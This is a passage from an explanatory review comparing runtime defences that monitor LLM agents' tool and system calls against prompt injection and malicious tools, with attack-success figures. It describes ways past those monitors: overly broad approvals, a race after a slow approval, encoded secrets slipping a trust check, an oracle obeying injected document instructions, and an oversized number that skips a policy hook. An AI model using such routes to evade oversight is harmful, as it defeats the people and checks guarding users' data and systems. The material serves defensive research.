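|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, with fixed rules | 89.41% | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 100% | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a model | 12.94% | 11.47% | 1.18% |
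| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 50.59% | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 7.06% | 10.59% | 72.94% |

The three defences that read only tool calls either missed the malicious tools or made the agent useless. LlamaGuard-Tool refused about 72% of harmless tool calls when there was no attack. AgentSpec stopped some malicious tools only by accident, because it refused so many other calls that the agent never reached them. AgentSentinel often acted too late. In the validate_patch case, it recognised the deletion and killed the process after the file was gone. It also lacked information it needed, such as the address and contents of web requests. In 32 of 100 network attacks, it judged the connection to the attacker safe, compared with 2 for AgentBouncer.

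AgentBouncer's fixed rules and stored decisions save money and time by handling nearly all decisions without the arbiter. Tasks without an attack required an average of 28,167 decisions each, of which the arbiter made 7.8. Sending every decision to the arbiter would have cost about $13 and taken 25 hours per task. When Joos and Pradel removed the arbiter and refused whatever the profile didn't cover, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks.

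Of the 36 attacks that still succeeded, most were single steps that aren't clearly harmful by themselves, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without misusing it. Others succeeded because the arbiter lacked information. It receives a file's name but not the text a tool writes to it, and 5 of the 20 attempts to put malicious code into ~/.bashrc got through. Two attacks used permissions that were too broad. In one, the arbiter had let a search program read a harmless file under /sys and extended the approval to the whole folder. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how the arbiter would perform against an attacker who keeps rewriting them.

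The log task could run into the same problem with broad permissions. Each of the 212 deletions is a new request, and judging them all at 3.3 seconds per model call would take about 12 minutes. The arbiter could avoid this delay by approving the first deletion and extending the approval to everything in /srv/build/logs, but then it would never check the deletion of audit-2026-08.log. Its instructions warn against extending approval to folders that also hold sensitive files, but it doesn't receive a list of the folder's contents.

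A slow decision also leaves time for the request to change. AgentBouncer uses seccomp to pass each call to a separate process. If the kernel rereads a file name from the program's memory after the approval, another thread has about three seconds to replace it, compared with microseconds in Watson's tests. Joos and Pradel don't discuss this race. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, also consults a model about unclear cases, but it cancels the call and stops the process while it waits. After an approval, the kernel restarts the call and checks the actual file or address before continuing.

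### A list of permitted calls before the tool starts

*AgentKernel* reverses the order, so that the system evaluates the meaning of a tool call first and then turns the verdict into limits that the kernel enforces. The paper describes four layers:

1. Fixed rules compare the tool call with the agent's permissions and with the tool's *manifest*, a declaration of the files, network access and other resources it needs.
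2. If the rules can't settle the case, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's goal, and it may ask a person.
3. The system computes a list of permitted file paths and network addresses and installs it in the kernel. The list applies to the tool and every process it starts.
4. Afterwards, the system compares a record of what happened with the agent's plan. This can expose an agent that claims to have done something it never did.

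The paper claims a property called *semantic–syscall closure*. For a tool call t, it amounts to this:

```
system calls made by t and its child processes  ⊆  Allow(t)

Allow(t) depends on:  the tool call, the agent's permissions,
                      the tool's manifest, and labels on the data used
```

If the manifest of validate_patch lists only the project folder, the kernel refuses to delete /etc/gshadow, whatever the tool's code contains. No model has to recognise the deletion as suspicious. But the tool's author writes the manifest and could declare a need to change files in /etc. The deletion would then depend on the agent's own permissions, and an agent that installs software may well have access to /etc. *AgentKernel* leaves open how to check a manifest against a tool's behaviour. As *AgenticOS* acknowledges, analysing the code can't always settle this.

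Closure also doesn't ensure that a permitted call serves the user's purpose. To run the find command in the log task, the kernel's list has to permit deletions in /srv/build/logs. It can't name the individual files unless something has listed them first, so the command deletes the audit records too. A list that permits connections to the mail service also permits email to either Dana. In both cases, every system call stays within Allow(t).

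The closure property covers only the tool and the processes it starts. If the list permits access to the Docker daemon, the daemon can do things the list doesn't permit. The paper describes a guardian program that pauses a process as soon as it breaks the rules, but a pause after a deletion would come as late as AgentSentinel's. The kernel has to refuse the call for closure to hold. The design has no formal proof yet, and the paper leaves measurements of its speed and security to future work, so whether it works in practice is much less certain than for AgentBouncer.

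### Deciding when an effect becomes permanent

AgentKernel decides before a tool starts, and AgentBouncer decides at each system call. Sometimes the evidence that an action is harmful appears later than either decision. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent sets up a project by following a guide from the internet, and one step is to install a *pre-commit hook*, a script that Git runs whenever someone records changes. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so refusing the file would interfere with ordinary work. But this hook steals a private key, and the theft becomes apparent only when the hook runs.

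Their monitor, Kairos, can therefore *defer* a decision as well as allow or refuse an action. It puts the new hook in a temporary layer over the project folder, so the agent can use the file while the real folder stays unchanged. When the agent records its changes, the hook runs and tries to send the key, and the policy blocks the attempt. The *oracle*, a model or person that makes the decision, then discards the hook based on this evidence. Tether's disposable file system works similarly, but Tether decides at the end of each command, whereas Kairos can wait through several.

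The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and Kairos sits outside it. File changes and network requests pass through Kairos in the same form whether they come from a tool or from a script the agent wrote. For each one, the policy asks three questions:

- Does an explicit rule forbid it? If so, Kairos refuses it, and the oracle can't override the refusal.
- Do the values that determine where it goes or what it runs come from a trusted source, such as the user's request?
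- May the data it carries go to that destination?

Kairos allows the action if nothing forbids it and the answers to the other two questions are yes. Otherwise it defers the action.

To decide whether a value comes from a trusted source, Kairos compares it with values the agent has received from such sources, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. An agent can evade this check by encoding secret data, and an attacker's value passes if it is identical to a trusted one. If the company treats the user's address book as trusted, dana@example.net would pass too. Kairos is more likely to protect the audit records, because if it defers the deletions, the oracle can review all the file names while the files still exist.

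On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the 82.7% it completed without a defence. With the same model, Progent let through 11.5% of attacks, and the agent completed 38.0% of tasks under CaMeL. When Kairos was changed to refuse everything it would normally defer, it stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed 42.7% of tasks. Most of the security therefore comes from the policy, while the oracle lets the agent complete tasks that those refusals would block.

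Kairos did less well in two harder tests. In the first, which used open-ended tasks, it let through only 1.7% of attacks, but the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without Kairos. Much of the loss came from tasks in which Kairos held two or more actions that later steps depended on. In the second, against AutoDojo's attacker, which rewrites its instructions, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

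These tests gave Kairos actions that were easier to interpret than those it would receive at the boundary of a real virtual machine. AgentDojo's tools are simulated functions, so the researchers wrote an adapter that gave Kairos each tool's name and arguments. In real use, it would have only file operations and web requests. The benchmarks show that Kairos can recover useful work, but they contain no attacks like the hook, in which each step is legitimate, so they hardly test the main reason for waiting.

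### Effects that can't wait on a copy

A file can stay in a temporary layer for as long as the oracle needs, but an email can't be recalled once it is sent. Kairos can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply, as if the mail service had accepted it. But it has to decide before sending the email, so evidence that appears afterwards can't affect the decision.

Holding an action also doesn't work if the agent needs the real reply. An agent that requests a web page can't continue with an invented one, so Kairos decides on such requests immediately. If the oracle refuses a held action, Kairos can discard the files but can't erase the stand-in reply from the agent's conversation, so it has to tell the agent that the action never happened.

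Actions also differ in whether a later action can reverse them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee, but it holds the email until the whole trip is settled. In a test, it sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have. This depends on someone correctly marking email as irreversible. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

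*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of delay to check how data moved during a task. In its example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Cordon holds the message until it has checked whether the summary depends on the key. It caught the problem in all 45 risky workflows before any harm was final, while imitations of existing defences caught it in 14. But Cordon and Atomix both work at the level of tool calls, so neither can hold what a script sends over a network connection it opens itself. Kairos can, because that traffic has to leave the virtual machine.

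### When the levels disagree

A system that combines several levels needs a rule for cases where one level approves an action and another doesn't. AgentBouncer, AgentKernel and Kairos differ in this rule and in where they take the task into account.

| | AgentBouncer | AgentKernel | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the task's meaning enters | When a system call has no stored answer | Before the tool starts | When the policy can't approve an action |
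| What users have to trust | The kernel, the fixed profile, the proxy and the arbiter's judgement | The manifests, the kernel, the rules and the model that applies them | The virtual machine, the monitor and the policy, plus the oracle for deferred actions |
| If a tool call looks fine but one of its effects doesn't | That system call fails and the tool continues | The kernel blocks anything outside the list | Kairos refuses the effect, or holds it for the oracle |

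AgentKernel combines policies by intersection, so an action needs permission from all of them. A mistake in one policy therefore can't grant access that another denies, but wrong refusals add up. If three checks each refuse 5% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they refuse 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If all three rely on the same false manifest, they can all fail in the same way.

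Another way to limit the damage from a mistaken or manipulated oracle is to let it decide only what the policy defers, as Kairos does. Kairos treats an oracle failure or unreadable answer as a refusal, and Argus does the same with a late or missing verdict. Argus's model can approve an unclear action only if it reports at least 70% confidence. After a refusal, Argus kills only the process responsible and lets the agent try another way, up to ten times by default. Argus blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks across four agent models.

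A disagreement may also reveal a fault that a simple refusal would hide. *ToolGuardian* records differences between a tool's description and its observed behaviour as facts that a policy can use. An administrator could reject validate_patch altogether after its first attempt to delete a system file, instead of blocking the same attempt every time.

All these rules assume that each level gives an answer. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested this assumption on Oathpost, Shaw's own system, which applies one policy at four places, including a network proxy and a *hook* that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Two separate programs evaluate the policy, and if they disagree about which rules an action breaks, Oathpost gives no decision. By default, the action then goes ahead and Oathpost raises an alert, but a setting can change this.

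In 1,865 comparisons, the other three places reached the same decisions as the first. In five further cases, the hook never checked the tool call against the policy, because the call contained a whole number of 2⁵³ or more, which the hook couldn't process. If Oathpost was set to refuse calls it couldn't check, it blocked the call. Otherwise, the hook didn't stop the call and only added one to a count of missing records, so an agent could have avoided the check by including such a number.
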